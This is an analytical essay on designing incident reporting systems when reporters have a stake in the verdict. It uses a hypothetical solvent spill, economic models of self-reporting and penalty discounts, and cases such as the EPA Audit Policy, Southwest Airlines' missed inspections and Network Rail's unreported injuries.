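# Designing incident reporting when the reporter has a stake in how the incident is judged

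## What an incident report is for, and how the reporter's interest distorts it

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, given to a person or organisation that can act on it. Pilots, nurses, reactor operators, railway companies and, more recently, AI developers file them, some because the law requires it and some by choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues for incident reporting in AI on the grounds that, although it cannot undo an accident, it can limit further harm, show which controls are weak and guide the correction. These benefits depend on the quality of the account, and the people who know most about an incident are usually the ones with most to lose from describing it. An operator who skipped a check, for example, knows more about that check than an inspector will. A reporting system therefore has to be designed to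 get a prompt, full and truthful account from people who have a reason to withhold it.

An incident is an event that caused harm, or a failure of a safeguard that could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes much the same distinction. Hospitals often use "near miss" more narrowly. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines it as an incident that never reached the patient, and uses a separate term for one that reached the patient but did no harm. Whatever they are called, harmless incidents make up most of those reported. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

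The reporter is the individual, unit or organisation that gives the account. The recipient is whoever receives the account and can act on it. A stake is what the reporter gains or loses from how others judge the incident.

### One spill, from the tank to the verdict

Suppose a chemical plant stores solvent in tanks, and at 02:10 on a Tuesday one of them overfills. An alarm should have stopped the pump, but a technician bypassed it during maintenance nine days earlier and nobody restored it. An operator smells solvent and stops the pump by hand at 02:25. Several hundred litres lie inside the containment wall, but nothing has escaped the site and nobody is hurt, so this is a near miss. Suppose also that the law requires the plant to notify its regulator within 24 hours about any spill above 500 litres and any failure of a safety device.

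The incident was detected only because the operator smelled it. On a windier night, the day shift might have found a puddle, or nothing. A reporter's interest affects detection long before the event, when managers decide whether to fit a level recorder, how long to keep its logs and whether anyone reads them. A company that does not look for incidents can sincerely say it has none to report.

The operator must next decide what to report internally. He had signed the handover sheet without reading it, and the sheet listed the bypass. He can tell his supervisor everything, write "minor spill, cleaned up", or hose down the concrete and write nothing. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, treat the worker's own report as the first step in the process, and that step often fails. Pransky and colleagues surveyed 98 employees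 at several industrial sites, in work summarised by Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002) in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*. About 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of work-related health problems, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of being disciplined or labelled a "complainer".

Then somebody has to classify the event. The spill was between 450 and 700 litres, and the site manager writes 450. He files the bypass as a "maintenance deviation", a category the law doesn't mention. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they mean that the site doesn't have to notify anyone outside. Azaroff and colleagues describe a human resources manager who recorded only injuries that needed a hospital stay, three doctor's appointments or more than $200 of treatment.

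If the manager does accept that the law applies, they must still decide when the company "knew" and what to include in the outside notice. They could date the company's knowledge to 02:25, when the operator smelled solvent, or to Thursday, when the maintenance log turned up. Including the volume and the clean-up is uncontroversial, but the manager can defer the details of the alarm by listing it as "under review".

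The company also picks the investigators and sets their question. A team that asks why the operator was not watching the gauge will reach a different answer from one that asks why the alarm stayed off for nine days. Lawyers may prefer that investigators put little in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that firms suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it expects firms to do the same with AI incidents.

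Last, the regulator reads what has arrived and reaches a judgement, very possibly "operator error". *Sick Children Crying for Help*, a commentary on a set of reports about harm to children in medical care, notes that "failure to follow protocol" is a strikingly frequent cause in them. It asks whether supervisors filed some of those reports to put a warning on an employee's record.

Losses compound along such a chain. If detection, internal reporting, classification and outside notice each pass on 80% of incidents, the regulator hears of about 41% (0.8⁴). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern in public databases of AI incidents. Sudden, dramatic incidents that an AI system obviously caused are the most likely to be recorded, while slow and diffuse harms drop out. Hospital reporting systems pick up 7–15% of adverse events, according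 to WHO.

### Delay, partial disclosure and selective framing

An interested reporter can distort an account in three ways without stating anything false. Delay means holding back an account that the reporter could already have given, whether for a time or permanently. Partial disclosure means giving a truthful report that leaves out material facts, such as a notice that gives the volume of solvent but doesn't mention the alarm. Selective framing means choosing the order, emphasis or labels of true facts to steer the judgement. For example, a notice could include every material fact but open with the operator's inattention and leave the alarm until the ninth paragraph, under "maintenance observations". All three are harder for a designer to deal with than lies, because an inspector can't refute them with a single document.

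These faults can also be innocent. If the maintenance log really did surface only on Thursday, the notice was late because the investigation was slow. If the manager never heard of the bypass, the report omitted it out of ignorance. A manager who sincerely thinks that operators should watch gauges whatever the alarms do has made an honest error about what matters. To the regulator, the innocent and self-interested reports can look identical, even in the order of their paragraphs. They differ in what the reporter knew and when, and the evidence for that is in the plant's own records.

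A series of reports can reveal bias that a single report cannot. Honest guesses should err in both directions, so if forty spill estimates in a row fall just under 500 litres, something other than random error is affecting them. But the pattern does not prove concealment, because people search less hard for what they would rather not find, and the resulting ignorance skews reports in the same direction.

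People who don't report an incident are not always protecting themselves. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied a Dutch chemical plant that promised not to punish anyone for reporting and received about two reports a day. For 15 working days, 21 operators on one shift kept confidential diaries of mistakes they had made and then corrected. They logged 33, and said they would have reported three of them to the plant's own scheme. Managers had expected fear to be a major reason for not reporting, but no operator mentioned fear or shame. The operators thought the event taught nothing new, or that a full recovery had closed the matter, even though on average they rated the potential consequences as seriously as those of the incidents the plant normally heard about. The study covered a single shift at a plant with an unusually good reporting record, so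 it does not show that fear is rare elsewhere, but it does show that most corrected mistakes can go unreported even when people are not afraid to report them.

Other evidence also suggests that reporting fails for reasons besides the reporter's interest. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between employer recordkeeping and underreporting in the BLS Survey*, interviewed the people who keep injury records at workplaces in Washington State and found that 90% did not follow the federal recording rules. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* lists workload and poor reporting software alongside fear of penalties. But an employer can benefit from having an untrained record keeper, and the 90% figure doesn't distinguish firms that merely neglected training from those that neglected it because it suited them. The distinction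 matters for the remedy, because training and a shorter form will fix ignorance but won't stop a manager who understands the form from misreporting deliberately.

Framing is the hardest of the three to count, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes close to doing so. It matched AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and for 951 incidents it found passages that disclosed the relevant type of risk. For 365 of those incidents, the passages described harm only to the company, through fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. This is partly because such filings exist to tell investors about risks to the company. The pattern shows how true statements can leave out the people who were harmed, but it is weaker evidence that companies intended to leave them out.

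### Measuring timely, complete and accurate

The US public health agency CDC, in its guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, defines timeliness as the speed between steps. Two intervals matter for an incident report: the time from the event to awareness, when the reporter counts as knowing of the incident, and the time from awareness to the report's arrival. How quickly the report needs to arrive depends on what the recipient can still do. CDC cites a study of *Shigella*, a contagious gut infection, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began, enough time for the infection to pass to a second and a third round of people.

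A single report is complete if it contains all the material facts the reporter knew when sending it, and an auditor can score it by the share of those facts it includes. For a whole system, the measure is the completeness rate, the share of reportable incidents that reporters report. CDC calls the equivalent for diseases sensitivity and writes it as A/(A + C), where A is the number of true cases reported and C the number missed. C is hard to measure because it requires data from outside the system. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* found that Brazil's health system logged an average of 170,429 work-related injuries and diseases a year, while the social security ministry logged 651,341. The health register is supposed to cover everybody, so it must be missing many cases.

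Accuracy is the share of a report's statements that match the best independent record, so a wrong figure lowers it. A blank field counts against completeness instead. For the system as a whole, CDC also uses the ratio A/(A + B), where A counts reports of actual cases and B counts reports of things that turned out not to be cases. A recipient who tells everyone to report everything will raise the completeness rate but also increase B.

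Speed conflicts with the other two, because a faster report is less complete. At three in the morning the operator can truthfully report a smell, a spill and a stopped pump. By Thursday the plant's staff know about the bypass, and finding out why nobody restored the alarm may take six weeks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, allows for this in its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). The format requires 19 items of information in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final one. The FSB also warns authorities against adding to a firm's difficulties at the outset of an incident.

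A reporter with a stake in the judgment can use the conflict between speed and completeness to excuse a late notice ("we are still establishing the facts") or a thin one ("that was only preliminary"). It is therefore fair to judge an early report by what the reporter knew at the time, and the final report by what the investigation later found.

### Three reporters, three stakes

The operator can lose his job, his overtime, his chance of promotion or his colleagues' good opinion. His supervisor, like a unit commander in the armed forces, answers for a unit's record and loses mainly when its numbers are bad. Azaroff and colleagues found that some bonuses and promotions depended on low injury rates, and that plants within one firm competed to record the lowest rate. The company faces fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual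 property can also lead firms to under-report. Each weighs what they could lose by reporting against what they could lose by staying silent, and those losses differ among the three.

A protection that works for one reporter may therefore do nothing for another. Anonymity can protect an operator who has two hundred colleagues, but it is less effective on a night shift of four, and it doesn't help the company if the regulator has to know which plant has the dead alarm. A ban on dismissing people who report does not protect the supervisor's promotion prospects. A rule that keeps the company's report out of court might persuade the company to report, but the operator could still lose his job because of what the report contains.

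Most of the research concerns individuals rather than companies. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, examined a French chemical plant's failure to report to its regulator and found very little earlier work on reports to outside authorities. Applying findings about nurses and pilots to companies therefore relies more on argument than on evidence. Because their stakes differ, the operator would prefer to emphasize the bypassed alarm and the company the unwatched gauge, so a recipient learns more from hearing both than from two reports by the company.

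### Learning and holding to account

Recipients use incident reports mainly for learning and accountability. Learning means working out why an incident happened so that the plant and others can prevent the next one. Accountability means establishing who was responsible and penalizing them or ordering them to change. For health care, WHO adds three more functions, which are issuing alerts, gauging overall risk and responding to patients and families, and cautions that the five are "not always compatible".

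Incident reports are most useful for learning when there are many of them, near misses included, and they give frank detail about causes. Names matter little for this purpose. Holding people accountable requires reports of serious events that identify the parties and give facts that will stand up at a hearing. The two purposes conflict most over the facts that would teach others the most, because those facts also tend to do the most harm to the person who reports them. For example, if a plant's alarm had been off for nine days before an incident, staff at every other plant with that alarm need to know, but it is the most damaging thing the plant could report.

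In health care, reporting systems built for accountability typically receive few reports, and the threat of sanctions can make hospitals reluctant to report incidents they can conceal, according to *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005). Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems serving both accountability and learning are rare. They suggest building a separate system for each.

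The case for separating learning from accountability is strong but not complete. Leape and Abookire themselves think people can and should learn from accountability systems, provided somebody investigates the reports and passes on the lessons. Hospitals see "all risk and no gain" in reporting partly because most reports bring no response. Accountability can also prevent harm directly. Kesari, whom Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because they deterred careless practice. Separate systems would also still depend on the same facts. The operator knows that the sentence about the alarm would hurt him in either system, and any leak from the learning system to the accountability system would again give him a reason to keep quiet.

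The two uses tend to go through different channels. An internal channel carries reports to people in the reporter's organisation and is used more for learning, although the supervisor who reads the operator's report may also write the operator's appraisal. A regulator-facing channel carries reports to a public authority with power over the reporter and is used more for accountability. Regulators have stakes too. Wei and Heim note that some may avoid inviting reports that could reflect badly on themselves, and that reporters may place more trust in a public body with no power to punish. An organisation's report to its regulator usually begins as an internal one, so whatever the operator leaves out at 02:25 will also be missing from the regulator's copy unless somebody looks for it.

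## Making reporting cheaper than silence

Once the manager of the solvent plant has read the maintenance log, he can tell the regulator about the bypassed alarm or keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. He will tend to choose whichever he expects to leave him better off. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models this choice, and much of the later economics of self-reporting builds on it. The model covers incidents that are also breaches of the law, and shows how much the penalty must be reduced before an offender is better off reporting.

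### The basic model

Suppose the regulator examines a plant with probability p, and an examination always reveals any breach. A violator who stays silent pays a sanction S if the plant is examined. A violator who reports before any examination pays a smaller sanction r for certain, and the regulator leaves the plant alone. Silence costs pS on average, so a violator who cares only about the average cost will report whenever r is no more than pS. If p is 0.2 and S is $1 million, silence costs $200,000 on average, and the violator will report if r is at most $200,000. The self-disclosure discount, the gap between S and r, must therefore be at least $800,000, or 80% of S.

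In the model, a discount that big doesn't change how many managers break the rules, provided r is exactly pS. A manager deciding whether to leave an alarm bypassed expects a penalty of 2 with or without the discount. Cutting r further would still produce reports, but it would also lower the expected penalty for the breach.

Society gains in two ways. The regulator saves effort because it needn't examine plants that have already reported a breach. Take 1,000 plants, of which 100 are in breach. Without self-reporting, the regulator must examine 200 plants to keep p at 0.2. If the 100 report themselves, it examines a fifth of the other 900, which is 180, and deterrence stays the same. Self-reporting also removes uncertainty. Most people would rather pay 2 for sure than run a one-in-five risk of paying 10, so a scheme that spares them the risk leaves them better off. Early word of a toxic spill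 can also help someone limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, but it matters more for incident reports than the other two.

Self-reporting also adds handling costs, because the regulator collects penalties from all violators instead of only those it catches. If a violator would otherwise be examined with probability p, an examination costs c, and handling a penalty costs d, self-reporting saves pc − (1 − p)d per violator. At p = 0.2, it saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a penalty, which may not be true of trivial breaches.

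The model also implies that the discount for confessing should be large when the police have almost no evidence and shrink as they build their case. By that logic, the plant manager should get better terms for reporting the spill on the night it happens than on the morning inspectors ask for the maintenance log.

Many offenders still stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty reductions for reporting are often too small given the odds of detection, that people misjudge those odds or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that some know the authorities are unlikely to find them.

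*Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) covers offenders who differ in how likely they are to be caught. Suppose a breach does harm worth 3 and the sanction is still 10. A plant beside a busy road, with a 60% chance of detection, expects to pay 6, twice the harm. A remote plant with a 10% chance expects to pay 1. If the regulator offers reporters a penalty of 3, the roadside plant reports and pays an amount equal to the harm, while the remote plant keeps quiet. Innes concludes that the best scheme draws reports only from violators who run a high enough risk of detection. This is an efficient way to deter crime, but it is awkward for incident reporting because the incidents that stay hidden are the ones the regulator was least likely to find itself.

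Offenders can also lower their chance of being caught. The operator can hose down the concrete, and the manager can get rid of the log. If hiding costs 0.3 and halves the chance of detection to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 1. Silence then costs 1.3 in total, so nobody would choose to report for a penalty of 2. Innes (2001) argues in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* that this strengthens the case for self-reporting, because people who report don't spend money on hiding, and the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement when fewer people are working against it.

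### The costs a regulator cannot waive

Besides the official penalty, a violator who confesses may face lawsuits from neighbours over the fumes, lost customers and higher insurance premiums. Let L stand for these losses, which follow whether the violator or someone else reveals the incident. The regulator can cut r to zero but cannot waive L. With L included, the expected cost of silence is p(S + L) and the cost of reporting is r + L, so a violator reports only if r is no more than pS − (1 − p)L. The term (1 − p)L appears because reporting makes certain a loss that silence would probably have avoided.

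With L = 3 and the other numbers as before, the expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 13, or 2.6. The loss from reporting is at least 3, so even a full amnesty doesn't make reporting the better choice. The table shows which changes would alter this result.

| Situation | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting under full amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, S = 10, L = 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Detection rises to p = 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
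| Sanction rises to S = 13 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Confidentiality cuts L to 2, for reporters only | 2.6 | 2 |

Reporting under amnesty costs less than silence if p exceeds 3/13 (about 23%), if S exceeds 12, or if confidentiality brings a reporter's L below 2.6. Raising p requires inspections, or records that the plant doesn't control. A higher sanction is easy to write into law, but a firm can't pay more than it owns, and a larger sanction gives it reason to spend more on concealment. Confidentiality costs the regulator little, but it can keep information about the fumes from the neighbours, who may be the people who most need to know.

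The example also assumes that the public reacts the same way to a confession as to a discovery. If people are angrier about a cover-up, the loss after discovery will be larger than the loss after a report. Once the loss after discovery exceeds 5, the expected loss from silence exceeds 0.2 × 15, or 3, and the amnesty works. A regulator can encourage this difference by stating publicly which firms came forward and which it caught.

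Even a modest L offsets much of a discount. With L = 1, the reporting penalty has to fall from 2 to 1.2. Violators with a 20% chance of detection can expect to pay less by staying silent than by reporting for half the penalty, so a regulator who offers that discount and receives no reports can't conclude that there is nothing to report.

The analysis so far treats the company as a single reporter. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, model it as an employer and an employee who gains from some harmful act, such as skipping a slow safety procedure. They find that the authority should give the employer a partial amnesty when the employee confesses. Employers who tolerate the practice then have a reason to encourage confession, while the remaining penalty still gives them a reason to prevent the practice. Any immunity for the employee has to be set separately.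 When the employer does the reporting, the best policy in their model is a reduced penalty for the employer and the full one for the employee. That may suit deliberate misconduct, but if an operator had signed a handover sheet without reading it, his company could reduce its own penalty by reporting him, which would give him a strong reason to hide the facts from it.

### How fines discourage looking

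So far the manager knows about the alarm, but he might have decided not to open the log. Investigating can expose a company to fines. In the 1990s, a costly review of the Coors Brewing Company's brewery in Golden, Colorado, showed that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation.

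Their model adds the assumption that a firm which investigates itself is more likely to get caught, because audits leave documents that inspectors can find and employees who know what the audit found. Suppose a hidden fault does harm worth 3, the fine is 10, and the chance of detection is 15% for a firm that never looked and 30% for one that did. After looking, the firm faces an expected fine of 30% of 10, or 3, for a fault it leaves alone. This equals the harm, so the firm will fix any fault that costs less than 3 to fix. The fine gives the right incentive only to a firm that has already looked.

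If a fault costs 2 to fix, society gains 1 when the firm finds and fixes it. But the firm expects to pay only 1.5 if it never looks, so finding the fault leaves it 0.5 worse off, even before it pays for the audit. If the fault costs 4 to fix, the firm won't fix it even if it finds it, so looking only doubles the expected fine. Firms look too little for both reasons. Punishing only negligence removes the penalty for faults that aren't worth fixing, but a firm can still lose money by finding one that is.

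Pfaff and Sanchirico would solve this by fining firms more if they didn't look. If the fine in the example is 20 for firms that never looked and 10 for those that did, the expected fine is 3 in both cases. But regulators can rarely tell which firms have looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico test three signs that regulators can observe.

One sign of whether a firm investigated is how the regulator discovered the fault. Suppose a revealing document turns up in 70% of the cases where the firm had investigated and in 20% of those where it hadn't. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the lower multiple as one-third, but the sums work only with one and a third.) Disclosure is another sign, since a firm can't prove a fault it never looked for. The article also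 proposes "inverse negligence", an extra fine for any fault the firm would have fixed had it known. This rule would punish ignorance, whereas criminal law usually treats knowledge as making an offence worse.

These schemes need good estimates of how investigation changes the odds of detection, which a regulator may not have. A simpler approach is to require specific monitoring, such as fitting a level recorder, keeping its data for a year, and reviewing the bypass list every week. A breach of these duties is easy to prove, and the manager can no longer avoid bad news by not reading the log.

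### When silence gives a firm away

Silence can be informative even without a fine. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a firm can't hide bad news by withholding it. Suppose that plants have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each plant knows its score and can prove it but can't fake it. If every plant stayed silent, customers would assume a score of 50, so the plants above 50 would publish theirs. Customers would then assume that a silent plant scored 25 on average, so the plants between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only the worst plant has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers assume that any silent plant has the lowest score.

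Regulators rarely see anything like this, and Ronald Dye gave one reason in 1985. The argument works only if outsiders are sure that the firm knows its score. Suppose half the plants have never measured theirs and can't prove that they haven't. A silent plant may then be ignorant, with an expected score of 50, or it may be hiding a low score. Customers assume that every silent plant scores about 41, the average across both groups, so plants that know they are above 41 publish and those that know they are below it keep quiet. When fewer plants can plausibly claim ignorance, a smaller share of those that know their scores can hide them. If only one plant in ten hasn't measured, the cut-off falls to 24.

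This makes a duty to look more valuable than it first appears. Besides finding faults, it stops a firm that knows about a fault from passing as one that honestly doesn't. But even a well-instrumented plant has ordinary weeks with nothing to report, and outsiders can't tell them from weeks with a concealed spill. Dye's problem is therefore worse for incidents than for safety scores, because there may have been nothing to disclose. If every plant must sign a return, even when it has had no incidents, a plant hiding a spill can't just stay silent and has to make a statement that inspectors can later show to be false.

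### What the EPA's discount brought in

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that disclose their own violations under its Audit Policy. EPA fines have an "economic benefit" part, which recovers what the firm saved by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" part, which is punishment. Under the 2000 version of the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates. If the firm found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA waives 75% of the gravity part. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

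By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's Audit Policy, which the agency took as a sign of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases the EPA had brought through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations and 17% of those in the ordinary cases. Before any discount, the average fine per violation was $5,674 for disclosers, compared with $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA had publicised, 511 were failures by one telephone company, GTE, to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

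The exclusion of potentially serious harm must account for some of this, since a firm with a dangerous leak may not qualify. But the structure of the discount would produce the same pattern without it. If x is the gravity share of the fine and p is the risk of detection, a firm that reports still pays 1 − x of the fine, while a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay p of it. Reporting is therefore cheaper when p exceeds 1 − x, whatever the size of the fine. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so reporting would have been cheaper at any detection risk above about 2%. A company that has spent years not replacing a scrubber has saved a great deal, so gravity may make up much less of its fine. If the gravity share is a third, reporting is cheaper only when the detection risk is above two-thirds.

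The risk of private lawsuits also makes firms more reluctant to disclose pollution than paperwork violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a late form usually can't support a private suit once the firm has disclosed and corrected it, while disclosed emissions may help neighbours claim damages. In the terms used above, L is close to zero for paperwork and large for pollution, and firms mostly used the policy to disclose paperwork violations.

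Some firms may also have disclosed small faults to draw attention away from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not confirm this, but *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) found that disclosers faced fewer inspections afterwards. That would make the tactic worthwhile, since a firm that reported a minor fault would be less likely to have its other faults detected.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from voluntary disclosers, and that disclosers who had committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. On average, then, the regulators' trust seems to have been deserved. In an earlier version of the study, circulated in 2008, they found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution, but the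 evidence was strong only for those with clean records. They found no such effect for facilities with worse histories. A regulator that eases enforcement after any disclosure therefore gives the same reward to firms that will respond very differently. The regulator can use compliance history, which it already holds, to tell these firms apart.

Studies disagree about whether more enforcement brings more disclosures, as the model predicts. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used it but whose violations came to light in the same period. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, mostly to disclose violations of reporting requirements. The study found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy.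 But every company in the comparison group had a known violation, so the group probably contained many firms that regulators were already watching closely, which would hide any effect of inspections. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by contrast, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been the target of enforcement.

Neither result shows much about what kind of enforcement works. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, reporting Short's research, emphasizes regulators' "watchful eyes" rather than their threats in explaining whether firms keep their promises to police themselves. A higher p and a higher S are interchangeable in the model, but in practice a visible inspector may have more effect than a larger fine that managers think they will never pay.

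### Southwest Airlines and the price of a discount

Penalty discounts attract another kind of abuse, in which a firm collects the reward for disclosing a violation but does not stop the violation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an airline avoid a civil penalty if it discloses a violation, stops it at once and corrects it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fatigue cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The FAA inspector who oversaw the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft.

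The case became public a year later, after two other FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million. It alleged that the 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights while overdue for inspection, and another 1,451 in the nine days after Southwest found the problem. Six of the aircraft had cracks. Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million.

The airline reported the fault to the regulator but did not meet the condition for leniency, which was to ground the 46 aircraft. Grounding them would have cost far more than filing a disclosure, and the official who could have insisted on it didn't. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that the local FAA office had become too close to the airline. An inspector who has accepted a disclosure also has a stake in the outcome, because any further finding against the airline reflects on his own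 judgement.

The inspector general recommended that inspectors verify that the airline has corrected the problem and that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts it. These steps delay leniency and make it slightly less attractive, but they also prevent an airline from getting it by persuading one person. An agency can keep most of the incentive to come forward by granting leniency provisionally when the report arrives and confirming it only after someone outside the local office has checked that the aircraft are grounded.

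## Deciding which events must be reported, and who classifies them

Penalties and discounts for reporting matter only for events that a company has a duty to report. The manager of the solvent plant avoided that duty by putting the spill at 450 litres, below the 500-litre threshold, and calling the bypass a "maintenance deviation". Rule-makers can tie the duty to harm, to an event that people on site can observe, or to a judgement that risk has increased. Their choice largely determines how much discretion the manager has in classifying an event.

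### Harm, events and judgements

A rule based on harm requires a report when somebody is killed or hurt, or when damage passes a set amount. Injured people have their own reasons to come forward, which makes these incidents harder to hide. But the report arrives after the damage, the rule doesn't cover near misses, and whether a failure is reportable depends on chance. If the operator had slipped in the solvent and broken his leg, the same dead alarm would have led to a reportable injury. Companies can also dispute the cause, for example by blaming a worker's bad back on an old medical condition.

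A rule based on observable events requires a report whenever a listed event occurs, such as a train passing a stop signal or a pump running with its alarm off, even if nobody was hurt and the cause is unknown. Its weakness is that somebody must anticipate each event and describe it without gaps. Wei and Heim cite US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report breaches. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

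A rule based on judgement requires a report when an event shows that risk has risen, or often that it has risen "significantly". Such a rule can cover events that nobody foresaw, but until the regulator hears of an event, only the manager who would lose by reporting it can decide whether he has to. Even an honest manager may not know the answer. To work out whether the dead alarm made a serious spill more likely, engineers would need to know how often the tank nearly overfills, how reliably operators notice, and whether other alarms were off too. The plant itself runs the investigation that would find this out. Until the investigation ends, the manager can truthfully say that nobody has established an increase in risk, and he can keep saying so if it never starts.

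The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to pass on information with significant implications for public safety. According to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a plant can't avoid this duty by never "finding" the information significant, because the steps it took to evaluate the information can show that it thought so. This evidence exists only if the plant evaluated the information in the first place.

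Carmakers have exploited vague wording too. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it wanted, some manufacturers denied that faults in their cars were safety-related. One of them later voluntarily recalled cars for the same faults.

### Estimates near a threshold

Somebody has to estimate whether an accident meets a numerical threshold, even though a number looks more objective than a word like "significant". The US armed forces, for example, sort accidents into classes partly by the cost of the damage, and the class affects who investigates. Suppose an outside board investigates any accident costing $1 million or more, and the unit involved investigates the rest. An aircraft lands hard and damages its undercarriage. The unit's engineers estimate the repair at $960,000, using a reconditioned part and their own mechanics'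 wages. With a new part and a contractor's hourly rate, the estimate would be $1.15 million, and the outside board would investigate.

Both estimates are defensible, but the lower one leaves the investigation to the unit whose maintenance may have been at fault. A fixed price list would remove some of the discretion. The service could also have an outsider check any estimate within 20% of the threshold. The unit would then have to get its figure below $800,000 to avoid the check, and an understatement that large is easier to prove. Alternatively, the rule could disregard cost and require the outside board to investigate whenever an aircraft needs a new undercarriage.

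### The missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail runs Britain's railway tracks and signals. Around 2010 it had about 35,000 employees, and another 65,500 people worked on its projects for contractors. Regulations known as RIDDOR required railway companies to report two main categories of non-fatal injury to the Office of Rail Regulation. Major injuries were those on a list that included amputations, most fractures and hospital stays of more than 24 hours. A "lost time" injury left a worker unable to do the full range of normal duties for more than three consecutive days. A track worker whose hurt wrist limited him to answering phones for the next week therefore had a reportable injury, even if he never missed a shift.

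RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, estimated in its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries went unreported in the five years to March 2010. These were 37–42% of all the lost-time injuries it thought had occurred in Network Rail's maintenance and infrastructure projects. About 80% of the unreported injuries were in infrastructure projects, where most of the injured worked for contractors.

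Network Rail judged contractors partly by their accident frequency rate, the number of reportable injuries and deaths per 100,000 hours worked. The rate counted a death the same as a four-day sprain, and in a small company one extra sprain could mean missing the year's target. In 2006 Network Rail suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of its safety performance. Some people in the industry thought Carillion had suffered partly for reporting honestly. Contractors worried more about losing future contracts than about the direct payments at stake, which were modest. The rate made up 6% of a scorecard for track-renewal contractors, and missing the target might cost a company up to £100,000 in a good year.

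Their workers had similar worries. As much as 80% of contract work may have gone to people with no guaranteed hours, who lost pay when they were off sick and feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. RSSB found that some companies had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and that some injured workers were paid to return on light duties so that no lost-time injury was recorded.

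Network Rail put its maintenance staff under pressure with a league table of 40 local units, introduced in 2007. In 2008/09 a unit lost 50 points for a reportable lost-time injury but could earn up to 80 for a good report on it, so on those two measures alone it could gain by reporting. The larger reward was for avoiding reportable injuries. By 2009/10 a team that went a year without one earned 10 points for each member, on top of the fleeces and mugs it already received. An average unit of 430 people would therefore lose 4,300 points if an injury ended its year-long run. Units in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the maintenance director. Frontline staff told RSSB that the table wouldn't stop them reporting, but their managers felt the pressure, and managers supplied the details that determined how an injury was classified. Staff noticed that after an accident some senior managers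 now first asked how long the injured man would be off, where they used to ask "How's the guy?"

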